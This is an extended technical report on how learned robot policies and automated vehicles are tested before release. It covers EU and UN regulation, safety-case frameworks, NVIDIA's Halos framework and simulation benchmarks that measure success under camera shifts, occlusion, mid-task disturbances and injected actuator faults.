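Unlike the ISO standards, the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law, and it is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a risk assessment and protective measures. Where a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. An outside body must also assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. A network that decides when to stop the arm near a person could therefore need outside assessment, while a policy that only moves the arm, with a conventional stop alongside it, might not. Whether a network whose weights stay fixed after release counts as self-evolving could be disputed. The Regulation does not prescribe a scenario matrix, but a manufacturer could include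 one in its evidence.

### The UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two regulations for self-driving vehicles, with matching technical requirements. One is a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

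By early December 2026, neither the global technical regulation nor the UN Regulation had changed what a manufacturer must do everywhere. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June and three abstained, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country still has to write it into its own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the UN Regulation should enter into force within about a month. But the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. The Regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do so by the end of January 2027.

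The rules combine several kinds of evidence:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life cycle, and auditors check it.
2. The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must also show that its test tools, including the simulator, are credible.
3. It submits a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver, whom the system must at least match.
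4. An assessor reviews the safety case and can run confirmatory tests.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in service and reports on their safety.

A scenario matrix belongs to the second step and cannot decide the outcome alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than "on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells test software, quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Under that check, a manufacturer could pass every simulated scenario and still have to explain why it ran so few tests on wet roads.

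The assessor's own tests also differ between vehicles. The European Commission explained in an April 2026 note on the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the scenarios for confirmatory tests depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. A motorway system and a city robotaxi would face different tests.

This flexibility leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. The forum's experts are writing guidance to make decisions more consistent, and a revised draft was due at a September 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework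 rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### How a passed matrix fits into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the arm will not injure the worker at this bench", and supports it with evidence such as test results, braking calculations and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It rests on assumptions, such as that only one person works at the bench. If a second person starts reaching in from the other side, the test results are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

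UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists topics for the developer to address but doesn't prescribe a set of tests or a pass mark. It also requires measurable indicators tied to the safety case's claims, so that data from use can show when a claim is false.

The University of York publishes more detailed instructions for building the argument. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide template arguments that a developer fills in. For the hand-over arm, the work would go roughly like this:

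1. The developer claims that the arm is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists.
2. The developer divides this into a claim about operation inside the ODD and another about what happens outside it, for example when the workshop lights fail.
3. For operation inside the ODD, the developer lists the hazardous scenarios, such as a hand entering the arm's path, and argues that the list is complete enough.
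4. The developer writes a safe operating concept, the rules that the arm must follow to control those hazards. One might be that it stops before it touches the hand.
5. The developer turns the concept into safety requirements for the whole arm and for its parts, such as the camera and the brakes.
6. The developer checks each requirement by testing, by mathematical proof, or both.

The matrix is used at the sixth step, and only part of it is relevant to any one requirement. For example, one requirement is that the arm must not strike a hand that enters its path. The worker reaches into the path in 3 of the 36 cells, one for each task, so 60 of the 720 episodes test this requirement directly. The other 660 provide little evidence that the arm meets it, however well the arm does in them.

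Sixty clean episodes with the hand-over arm do not establish the requirement either, because in SACE's template test results support only the claim that the robot passed. The developer must separately show that the tests were sufficient for the ODD, the testing was trustworthy, and the test platform represents the real robot closely enough.

| Further claim | How it could be false | Evidence for it |
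|---|---|---|
| The scenarios represent the ODD | Workers reach in from both sides, but the tests cover only one | Observation of the bench over many shifts |
| The oracle is right | The contact sensor misses light blows to the fingers | Video review of episodes that passed |
| The simulator is valid | The simulated arm brakes faster than the real one | Matching trials on the physical arm |
| The tested version is the released one | A technician changes the camera settings after the tests | A check of weights, settings and calibration before release |

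SACE calls for the required result of every test case, but its template has no separate claim that this result is correct. A developer who follows the template should add one, because a faulty oracle can record collisions as passes without any sign of the error in the totals. Simulation needs similar care. Hawkins and colleagues recommend it for tests that would put people at risk, which would include most tests of a hand in the arm's path, so the episodes that matter most for harm are the most likely to depend on a simulator.

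A safety case can also go wrong because its writers set out to prove what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe, and that they missed the fire hazard that most likely destroyed it. A developer with 720 successful episodes could make the same mistake by looking for an argument that fits the results instead of asking which hazards the matrix left out.

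### NVIDIA's Halos framework

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes how NVIDIA produces evidence for road-vehicle safety cases. The procedure is the company's own, and it sells some of the tools the paper recommends. The framework starts from individual safety requirements, each with a measurable target. One example requires the automatic brakes to work in every variation of a crash-avoidance scenario from NCAP, a public programme that rates new cars, with further random changes added ("additional fuzzing"). Another allows at most one uncontrollable traffic conflict per 20,000 hours of driving at intersections where the car has to turn across other traffic.

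To demonstrate the intersection target with 95% confidence, NVIDIA needs about 60,000 hours without such a failure. The hours must also reflect where customers drive, since extra motorway driving provides no evidence about intersections. The team therefore collects driving logs, picks out the relevant encounters and reruns them in simulation. It also alters some logs to create rare events, for example by adding a vehicle that blocks the view at a critical moment.

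The type of simulation needed depends on the requirement. For needless emergency braking, Topan and colleagues consider a replay of recorded sensor data sufficient, because the braking command itself counts as the failure. For collisions at intersections, they require a simulation in which other vehicles respond to the car. Replay is therefore useful for testing a single decision, but not a full episode.

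The framework also includes checks on other claims a safety case needs. To test the simulator, engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same software and sensor inputs, then measure how far the result differs from what happened on the road. Agreement on recorded drives is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate on altered drives, and Topan and colleagues say the realism of the alterations needs its own assessment. For the oracle, NVIDIA tunes its automatic analysis to flag too many events, and people review what it flags. This review removes false alarms but cannot catch failures the software didn't flag.

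NVIDIA also looks at how failures are distributed, because a good overall rate can hide accidents concentrated in one group. Topan and colleagues cite the example of a car that is safer than human drivers on average but mostly hits pedestrians in high-visibility vests. If results at some intersections are inadequate, the developer can improve the system or restrict its use there. The factory's safety engineer can likewise narrow the ODD when the arm fails a cell.

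Topan and colleagues describe how NVIDIA intends to build its evidence, but they present no results from a vehicle release that would show how well the method works. They report that TÜV Rheinland, an inspection company, assessed the safety management planning and test strategy for one of NVIDIA's driving systems. This assessment gives the plan independent support but does not measure how safely the system drives. They also expect robots to need the same kind of evaluation, though few robot makers have tens of thousands of hours of recordings from the places where customers will use their robots.

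### For and against a fixed public test suite

If every manufacturer runs the same fixed, public suite of scenarios with the same pass mark, a buyer can compare two robots, and an authority can repeat the tests and refuse approval if a robot fails. With a safety case alone, the manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios and writes the argument, and a small authority may lack the expertise to challenge either. The EU's approval rules for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, already standardise part of the work by setting parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must both use.

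The main objection to a single test suite is that manufacturers will design to the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A learned policy can adapt to a test without any such intent, because developers keep training it on similar scenes and releasing the version that scores best. The GR00T model with extra training on LIBERO, which failed in *ROBOGATE*, may be an example, though the cause of its failure is uncertain. A single suite would also suit some robots badly, since an arm at a bench and a robot that climbs stairs share few hazards.

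The strength of this objection depends on what the test measures. A manufacturer that designs to ISO 10218's stopping-distance test ends up with a robot that stops sooner, which is the purpose of the rule, while one that designs to 68 known scenes may end up with a policy that handles only those 68. Fixed tests are therefore a good basis for regulating brakes and force limits, but much weaker for judging how a policy behaves in situations it has not met.

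Regulators can reduce the problem by publishing the types of scenario and their ranges while keeping the exact values secret until the test. The assessor's confirmatory tests under the UN rules could work this way. *AVS #6*, by the simulation company Claytex, describes a similar aim in the EU's draft approval rules. The list of scenarios was meant to keep growing so that a vehicle would have to handle new ones without notice. Secret values make it harder to compare manufacturers tested on different days, and a manufacturer may contest a failure it could not have prepared for. An authority can limit both problems by drawing the values at random from the published ranges and releasing them with the recordings afterwards.

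## Simulation experiments on changed conditions and blocked views

Simulation suits tests of changed conditions because researchers can repeat a scene exactly. In most of the experiments, researchers take a policy that succeeds in a standard scene, change only one factor, such as the camera angle, and measure how far the success rate falls.

The more careful studies also pair each changed episode with an unchanged one that has the same starting state and random seed. Researchers can then see which episodes the change turned from success to failure, and which from failure to success.

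### LIBERO and memorised movements

Many of these studies build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm that Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks. A typical instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket. Each task has 50 starting arrangements, which makes 2,000 episodes.

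Developers usually train a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by shifts in object position too small to see. They tested three VLAs that score above 90% on the standard tasks (OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5) after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. New positions and new tasks lowered success the most, bringing it close to zero. With objects in new positions in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

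Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to memorised layouts and motions. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on empty space. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The arm also moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with random letters. These are individual examples rather than counts, but they are hard to explain if the policy was looking for the bottle.

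If a gate uses fixed positions, as the one for the factory's hand-over arm does, and those positions get into the training data, a policy could pass by repeating movements it learned for them.

### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under changes to seven factors, divided into 21 components. The table gives success rates in percent for three policies that scored at least 94% on the standard tasks.

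| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |

The camera viewpoint and the arm's starting pose were the most damaging factors overall. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some were large. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or swing by as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A loose mount in a factory would shift the camera by something closer to their mildest change, a turn of 2 to 10 degrees on the spot, so the camera figures overstate that risk.

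OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with rephrased instructions, but its success on the Object suite barely changed even when it was given no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object. A policy can therefore pass a test of rephrased instructions by ignoring them. To test whether the hand-over arm follows instructions, the developer would need episodes in which changing only the name of the bracket in the instruction changes the correct movement.

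Training on more varied demonstrations helped mainly when the test changed the same factors as the training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further demonstrations that varied every factor except the arm's starting pose. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. A developer who trains on the factors in a release matrix can likewise expect higher scores on those factors but little evidence about any others.

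Newer policies have improved on many of these scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven factors, and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. It is weaker when the viewpoint changes or the scene is heavily rearranged. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy trained only on ordinary LIBERO data scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus scenes. A 2025 list of the most damaging factors is therefore a poor guide to a candidate trained in late 2026, and each gate has to measure which factors most affect its own candidate.

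### Changes in the middle of a task

These benchmarks change the scene before the robot starts moving. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed it during the episode. It tested fourteen policies on 8,000 cases, running each case twice. The first run was undisturbed. In the second, the simulator replayed the same actions until the gripper came within 18 centimetres of a chosen object, then triggered one of eight events. The two runs were identical up to that point, so differences in how the robot had approached the object could not explain the result.

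Every policy did worse after the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows the average loss for each event across the fourteen policies.

| Event | Average fall in success (points) | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| The target object moves | 39.9 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Image noise begins and part of the image goes dark | 29.7 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| The destination moves | 27.9 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
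| The camera shifts | 25.8 | rise of 0.9 to fall of 55.9 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 11.8 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| An obstacle appears near the target | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| The colours change | 4.0 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| The lighting changes | 1.3 | rise of 0.7 to fall of 7.6 |

A moving target lowered scores the most on average, but policies differed in which changes affected them. Noise cut Fast-WAM's score from 43.4% to 0.3%, while a camera shift barely affected HiMem-WAM.

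The drop in success rate can also mislead. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, 11.0, but it had succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed runs, and the events turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but the events ruined only 20.8% of its successes. SmolVLA would do better under a gate that limited only the drop, so the gate also needs a minimum success rate after the change.

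One possible cause is delay, because many policies carry out a batch of commands before they receive a new image. Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size for four policies, but faster feedback alone did not solve the problem, since the loss remained between 11.1 and 23.0 points at every setting. X-VLA did worse with more frequent images, completing 10.8% of the disturbed runs when it received one every two actions and 39.2% when it received one every sixteen.

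For three policies, they also compared moving the camera before the episode with moving it partway through. The early change was harder on average. π0.5 succeeded in 79.5% of cases with the normal view, 51.3% with the changed view from the start and 55.3% when the view changed midway. But in 84 cases across the three policies, the robot succeeded with the changed view from the start and failed when the same change came midway. The hand-over arm's matrix turns the camera mount before each episode, so it would miss such failures.

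### Longer household tasks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested longer jobs in a simulated kitchen. They began with 16 tasks and kept the four that Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 completed in at least 12 of 20 unchanged episodes, because a drop in success is hard to measure when a policy already fails often. The four tasks were putting a pan and sponge in the sink to soak, rinsing the basin, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. GR00T then attempted each task from 20 starting situations, once unchanged and once under each of twelve changes, for a total of 1,040 episodes.

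With no change, GR00T succeeded 73.8% of the time. The table gives its success rates under each change, in percent.

| Factor and size of change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80%, 60% and 40% of normal | 72.5 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| External camera turned by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees | 73.8 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Robot's base displaced (standard deviation 2, 5 and 10 cm) and turned (2, 5 and 10 degrees) | 66.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
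| Blurred images (blur width 1, 2 and 4) | 55.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Blur was the most damaging factor. At level 3, the robot failed all 59 episodes that it had completed with clear images, each time before finishing the first step. Dimmer light made no detectable difference. In the camera tests, the robot did better at level 3 than at level 2, but only by 4 episodes out of 80, a gap that chance could easily produce.

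At the camera's level 1, success stayed at 73.8%, but 8 of the 80 episodes changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success. The average doesn't show the four new failures, which in a release test could be situations that customers meet every day.

These results come from a single policy, GR00T. Wang and colleagues considered two others, but those completed only 1 and 2 of 40 unchanged episodes. Even in unchanged episodes, GR00T completed only 14 to 16 of 20 per task, so it would fail the hand-over arm's rule of 18 in 20.

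### Blocked views

"Occlusion" covers several situations that need separate tests. An object may hide the target, the robot's own arm may block the view, a camera may fail, or something may hide a person. Researchers have studied hidden targets far more than the others.

*LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an extra object between the camera and something the robot needed to see, in 2,000 versions of the LIBERO scenes. With only the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.8% to 48.0%, and π0.5's fell from 90.0% to 40.6%. π0.5 succeeded in 67.9% of episodes when the destination was hidden, 29.8% when the object to pick up was hidden, and 9.7% when both were hidden. Li and colleagues suggest that putting something down tolerates a larger error than grasping it.

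A second camera on the robot's wrist recovered much of the loss. It added 2.2 to 8.3 points on the standard tasks, depending on the policy, and 22.1 to 45.5 points in the blocked scenes. An occlusion result therefore applies only to the set of cameras used in the test, and a developer who removes a wrist camera has to repeat the test.

Physical robots show similar losses. In trials reported in *Mind-VLA* (2026), the success rate of the paper's own policy fell from 67% to 54% when a barrier hid about a quarter of the target, and that of a comparison policy fell from 57% to 28%. Touching the barrier also counted as failure, so some of the fall may come from clumsy movement rather than poor vision. In simulation, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that success fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood near the target, mainly because the arm went for the wrong object.

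Success also depends on when the view is blocked. In *Recovering the View* (2026), policies learned from demonstrations in which the view was blocked at set stages of the task. π0.5 succeeded 42.0% of the time when testing followed the same schedule, but 4.0% when the view was blocked at random moments. The best policy, A-FAR, succeeded 69.7% of the time on the schedule, 20.3% at random moments, and only 50.0% with a completely clear view. A clear view was also a distribution shift, since the training included no unblocked episodes. A matrix that always blocks the camera at the same point in the hand-over would reward a policy for learning the schedule.

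The robot's own arm blocks the camera's view in many ordinary episodes. Standard scores already include this effect, so researchers rarely measure it separately. Li and colleagues mention the arm as a source of occlusion, but they test only occlusion by objects inserted into the scene. Researchers could isolate the arm's effect by comparing success rates with and without the arm in the simulated camera image.

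To simulate a failed camera, Fei and colleagues replaced images with black frames. When they blacked out only the external camera, the three policies they tested still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes using the wrist camera. With both cameras blacked out, success rates were close to zero. They did not report results for blacking out only the wrist camera. The noise event in *LIBERO-MAX* resembles a dirty lens because it covers part of the image as well as adding noise. X-VLA succeeded in 53.3% of cases after a mild version that covered 8% of the image, and in 28.0% after a stronger one that covered 16%.

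No person appears in LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MAX, RoboCasa-Shift or LIBERO-Occ, so none of them can measure how a robot behaves when something hides a person from its cameras. Results for hidden objects are a poor substitute because the right response is different. A good policy should locate a half-hidden bracket and continue, but if a stack of crates could be hiding a worker, the arm should slow down or wait, even though this can lower its task score. NVIDIA's altered road scenes, in which an added vehicle blocks the car's view, are closer to what the factory needs.

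### Checking that the task is still possible

If a change makes a task impossible, we can't learn anything about a policy from its failure, and that cell of the matrix blocks every candidate from release. In the most direct check for this problem, Li and colleagues replayed the original demonstration in each scene with a blocked view and kept the scene only if the demonstration still completed the task.

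Replay works there because the extra object leaves the target where it was. If the target moves, a robot replaying the old demonstration reaches for the wrong place. Testers then need a new demonstration or a program that can solve the scene, such as the scripted controller used for *ROBOGATE*. Zhang and colleagues automatically checked that each moved object was on a surface, visible, within the workspace and clear of other objects. These checks do not prove that every changed task is possible, and a planned human review is unfinished. MolmoAct2 completed two thirds of the cases, so most must be possible, but some of its failures could be on cases that no policy could solve.

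The level 3 blur in *RoboCasa-Shift* raises the same doubt. Wang and colleagues checked that the episodes started correctly and that the images were valid, but these checks do not show that anyone could do the task with such images. A person steering the simulated arm with only the blurred images could settle the question. If the person also failed, the sensible requirement would be for the robot to detect the blur and stop.

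### What a severity level means

Wang and colleagues fixed their severity levels before the formal tests, based on images and starting states rather than success rates. This prevents a developer from choosing levels that suit a candidate policy, but it doesn't put the factors on a common scale. For example, level 2 means a six-degree turn for the camera but a width of 2 for blur. GR00T scored 76.2% with level 2 dimming and 22.5% with level 2 blur, but this doesn't show that it generally tolerates darkness better than blur. The order might have reversed if level 2 dimming had meant 5% of normal light.

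*LIBERO-Plus* instead sets each scene's difficulty level by how many of four policies failed it, from none at level 1 to all four at level 5. This puts all the factors on one scale, but the scale depends on which four policies the researchers chose. Those policies also do worse at higher levels by definition, so a falling curve for any of them is expected. Fei and colleagues had already removed scenes that all or most policies solved, so the remaining set is harder than the conditions they first generated.

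*LIBERO-Occ* defines its occlusion levels by how much of the target is hidden, but the cut-offs differ between suites. A half-hidden target counts as light occlusion in the Spatial suite and medium in the Goal suite. In the hand-over arm's matrix, it counts as moderate.

The factory could base its levels on its ODD. For some months, the developer would record how far camera mounts slip and how much of each part the workers' forearms hide. The developer would then set level 2 of each factor at the value that only one shift in twenty exceeds. This would make level 2 equally rare for every factor, but some factors would still be more dangerous at that level than others.

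Even a well-defined level does not specify which scenes to use. Zhang and colleagues tested each event in two fixed settings, and success after the same type of event differed by up to 36.4 points between settings, partly because the scenes were different. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a rerun of part of LIBERO-Plus in which OpenVLA-OFT's results were within 4 points of the published ones for four factors but 30.9 points lower for object layout. The paper attributes the larger gap to a sample of only 16 tasks.

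### From single changes to combined ones

A robot in a factory can meet a loose camera and a dirty lens on the same day. The simplest way to predict the result from one-factor tests is to assume that each change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present. If s₀ is the success rate with no change, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with each change alone, the prediction for both together is:

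s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

If camera viewpoint changes and image noise affect success independently, the LIBERO-Plus figures for OpenVLA-OFT imply a success rate of 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1, or about 47%, when both are present. Fei and colleagues tested this kind of prediction for pairs drawn from six changes, with 2,000 trials each. The combined success rates were consistently lower than predicted. The tests used only one policy, so the gap may be larger or smaller for others.

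One-factor tests can mislead even if the assumption holds. Suppose the hand-over arm always succeeds in normal conditions and succeeds 90% of the time under each of two stresses. It would succeed in 81% of episodes with both stresses present, which is below the factory's requirement of 18 in 20. The factory's matrix never combines two stresses in one cell, so the arm could pass the matrix and still miss that requirement when both stresses occur together.

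Other results are consistent with this but don't test it directly. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the arm's starting pose and the objects' positions together, and π0.5 scored 72.6% on the Goal suite, down from a published 98.0%. They chose the size of the changes to produce enough failures to study, and did not report results for each change alone. *LIBERO-MAX* adds events to scenes that already include changes from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, but no run adds an event to a completely standard scene for comparison.

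The number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) recommends varying many factors at once and then estimating which of them are associated with failure. If the tester varies the factors independently and at random, this method efficiently finds the ones that matter on average. It can still miss a dangerous pair of conditions that occurs in only a few episodes, so a gate also needs a rule for which combinations to cover.

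### Success scores and injuries

Nearly all the results in these experiments are task success rates. In LIBERO, an episode succeeds once the objects reach the required arrangement, even if the arm hit something on the way. The obstacle event in *LIBERO-MAX* lowered success rates by only 4.5 points on average, but some arms may have gone round the obstacle and others may have pushed through it, and both would count as successes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety outcomes and warn that completing the task cannot establish that a policy is safe to deploy.

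Simulators can record contact without much technical difficulty. *Distracted Robot* (2025), a study of clutter, reports a second success rate that counts only episodes without collisions. A gate could do the same for every cell. It would also need to record what the robot does when it fails, because in the black-frame test, an arm that stops as soon as its cameras go dark and one that keeps swinging towards where the bracket used to be both score zero.

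## Experiments with hardware faults

A policy that works with a shifted camera can still fail when a gear wears or a motor weakens, because the arm no longer moves as commanded. In fault injection, testers deliberately introduce such a fault and check whether the robot completes the task, stops safely or does harm.

### Choosing a fault

To test a policy against a hardware fault, an engineer chooses how to model the fault, how severe it is, when it starts and how long it lasts. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four for a simulated 68-kilogram, four-legged robot. Its fault model multiplies one motor's torque by a factor between 0 and 1. In the tests, one random joint on each of 1,024 simulated robots lost all its torque five seconds into a 25-second run and did not recover. Knee faults were generally the hardest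 to handle.

Whether a fault is dangerous can depend on when it starts. If the hand-over arm's gripper weakens before it lifts a bracket, the bracket stays in the bin, but if it weakens during the hand-over, the bracket can fall on the worker. The factory's matrix sets how much gripping force the arm loses but not when, so the developer should add a start time to the cells for this fault.

Faults can affect any part of the robot:

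| Part | Typical faults | How to inject them |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Friction, loose gears, a weak or locked joint | Reduce a joint's torque or hold it in place |
| Sensors | Noise, missing data, miscalibration | Alter the readings before the policy receives them |
| Computing and communication | Delay, lost messages | Hold back or discard messages |
| Power | Loose battery contact, motor shutdown | Disconnect the supply while a frame supports the robot |

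The noisy laser data in *ROBOVAST* and the black camera frames in *LIBERO-Plus* are sensor faults. Most of the experiments below concern actuators.

Faults with the same label can differ physically. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give each joint a health value from 1 (sound) to 0 (disabled) and multiply the policy's command by it. If the command is a torque, a value of 0 leaves the joint limp. On their simulated Go2 and Cassie walking robots, however, the command is an offset from a default position, so at 0 the motor still holds the joint at that position, which is closer to a stuck joint than to a dead motor. A fault cell should therefore describe what the joint physically does.

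### Wear, heat and heavy loads in simulation

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, built a benchmark called RoboStress, which adds mechanical faults to the simulated arm in LIBERO. It uses four fault models:

- **Friction** resists movement most when a joint is almost still. At the highest severity, each of the four joints nearest the base needs 6.96 newton metres of torque to start moving, but friction falls towards 4.35 once it moves, plus a small amount that grows with speed.
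- **Backlash** is play in the gears. When a joint reverses, the motor turns through a small angle before the arm follows. The highest severity allows about 0.75 degrees either way at the same four joints, fifteen times the normal amount.
- **Compliance** is springiness. The joint bends under load and can overshoot when the load changes. The highest severity cuts stiffness to a fifth.
- **Gravity error** arises when the controller misjudges the weight it has to hold up, for example because the gripper is carrying something heavy.

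Lee and colleagues combined these into seven scenarios. Two represent a robot warming up, with either friction rising from 1.5 to 2 times normal during the episode or backlash rising from 5 to 15 times normal. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and π0, on all four LIBERO suites. They ran 20 episodes per task with each of three random seeds, for a total of 2,400 episodes per policy in each scenario.

They also tested a compensation method that keeps training the policy while the robot operates. It compares each commanded movement with the measured one. If the policy commands 10 millimetres and the arm moves 8, the error is −2 millimetres, and the method subtracts this from the command to get a new training target of 12 millimetres. It then slightly adjusts a small set of added weights so that later commands allow for the error. The table shows success rates in percent.

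| Scenario | π0.5 | π0.5 with compensation | π0 | π0 with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 97.0 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Heavy load | 44.1 | 56.8 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| Warming up, friction grows | 54.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| Warming up, backlash grows | 83.4 | 84.8 | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| Worn gears | 33.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 | 28.9 |
| All joints worn | 29.5 | 38.6 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Shoulder joints worn | 43.9 | 51.2 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
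| Elbow joint worn | 55.6 | 62.3 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Average of the seven faults | 49.1 | 56.6 | 41.7 | 44.2 |

Compensation helped in every fault scenario, but no success rate reached the 90% that the factory requires of its hand-over arm. The scores also depend heavily on the chosen severity. Under a heavy load, π0.5 with compensation succeeded 84.3% of the time at the mildest setting and 56.8% at the most severe.

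The warming scenarios test growing faults less than their names suggest. With friction fixed at 1.5 times normal for the whole episode, compensated π0.5 fell from 95.8% to 65.2%. Letting friction grow to twice normal lowered it by only another 4.7 points. Growth mattered more for backlash, where it accounted for 7.6 of the 11 points lost. The longest episodes also last only 11 to 26 seconds, depending on the suite, whereas a real motor usually takes much longer to warm up.

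Lee and colleagues also ran trials on two physical arms, one new and one a year old, with 25 episodes for each of four tasks. Compensation raised π0.5 from 43% to 76% on the new arm and from 43% to 74% on the old one. These gains are weak evidence about wear, because the uncompensated policy did equally badly on both arms and the method mostly corrected errors already present in the new one.

Compensation also complicates a release gate because it changes the policy's weights during the test. In the simulated tests, the adjusted weights carried over from one task to the next, so results could depend on the order of the tasks. The factory would have to decide whether to freeze the weights after testing or approve the updating process. A policy that keeps training during operation is also a clearer case of "self-evolving" behaviour under the EU Machinery Regulation than one with fixed weights.

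The method may also create a safety problem because it does not require the cause of an error to be identified. If a worker's forearm blocks the robot's arm, the shortfall in movement could look like friction, and the training target would be a larger movement. One contact would probably change little, because each update is small, but repeated contacts might add up. The benchmark records only task success, and Lee and colleagues state that their gains are not safety guarantees. A gate for such a policy should include episodes in which a padded obstacle blocks the robot's arm and a sensor measures how hard the arm pushes.

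### Continuing after something has gone wrong

Some faults last only a moment but leave the task in disarray. A gripper that slips once may work perfectly afterwards, with the bracket lying on its side. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, tested whether policies can continue from such states. They did not inject hardware faults, but their 2,000 simulated states resemble what a brief fault can leave behind. Half come from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. They built the states in three ways:

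- They took natural failures from recorded runs and chose the point at which the robot had clearly gone off course.
- They added random offsets to the policy's movements during the first 150 steps, then let it continue undisturbed.
- A person steered the simulated arm into trouble and then completed the task, which proved that recovery was possible.

RoboTwin uses only natural failures. Of LIBERO's 200 test states, 42 come from natural failures, 127 from disturbed movements and 31 from human operators. To test a policy, the simulator replays the recorded actions up to the chosen point and then gives the policy control. Every policy starts from nearly the same state, with the gripper and objects within 2 millimetres of their original positions.

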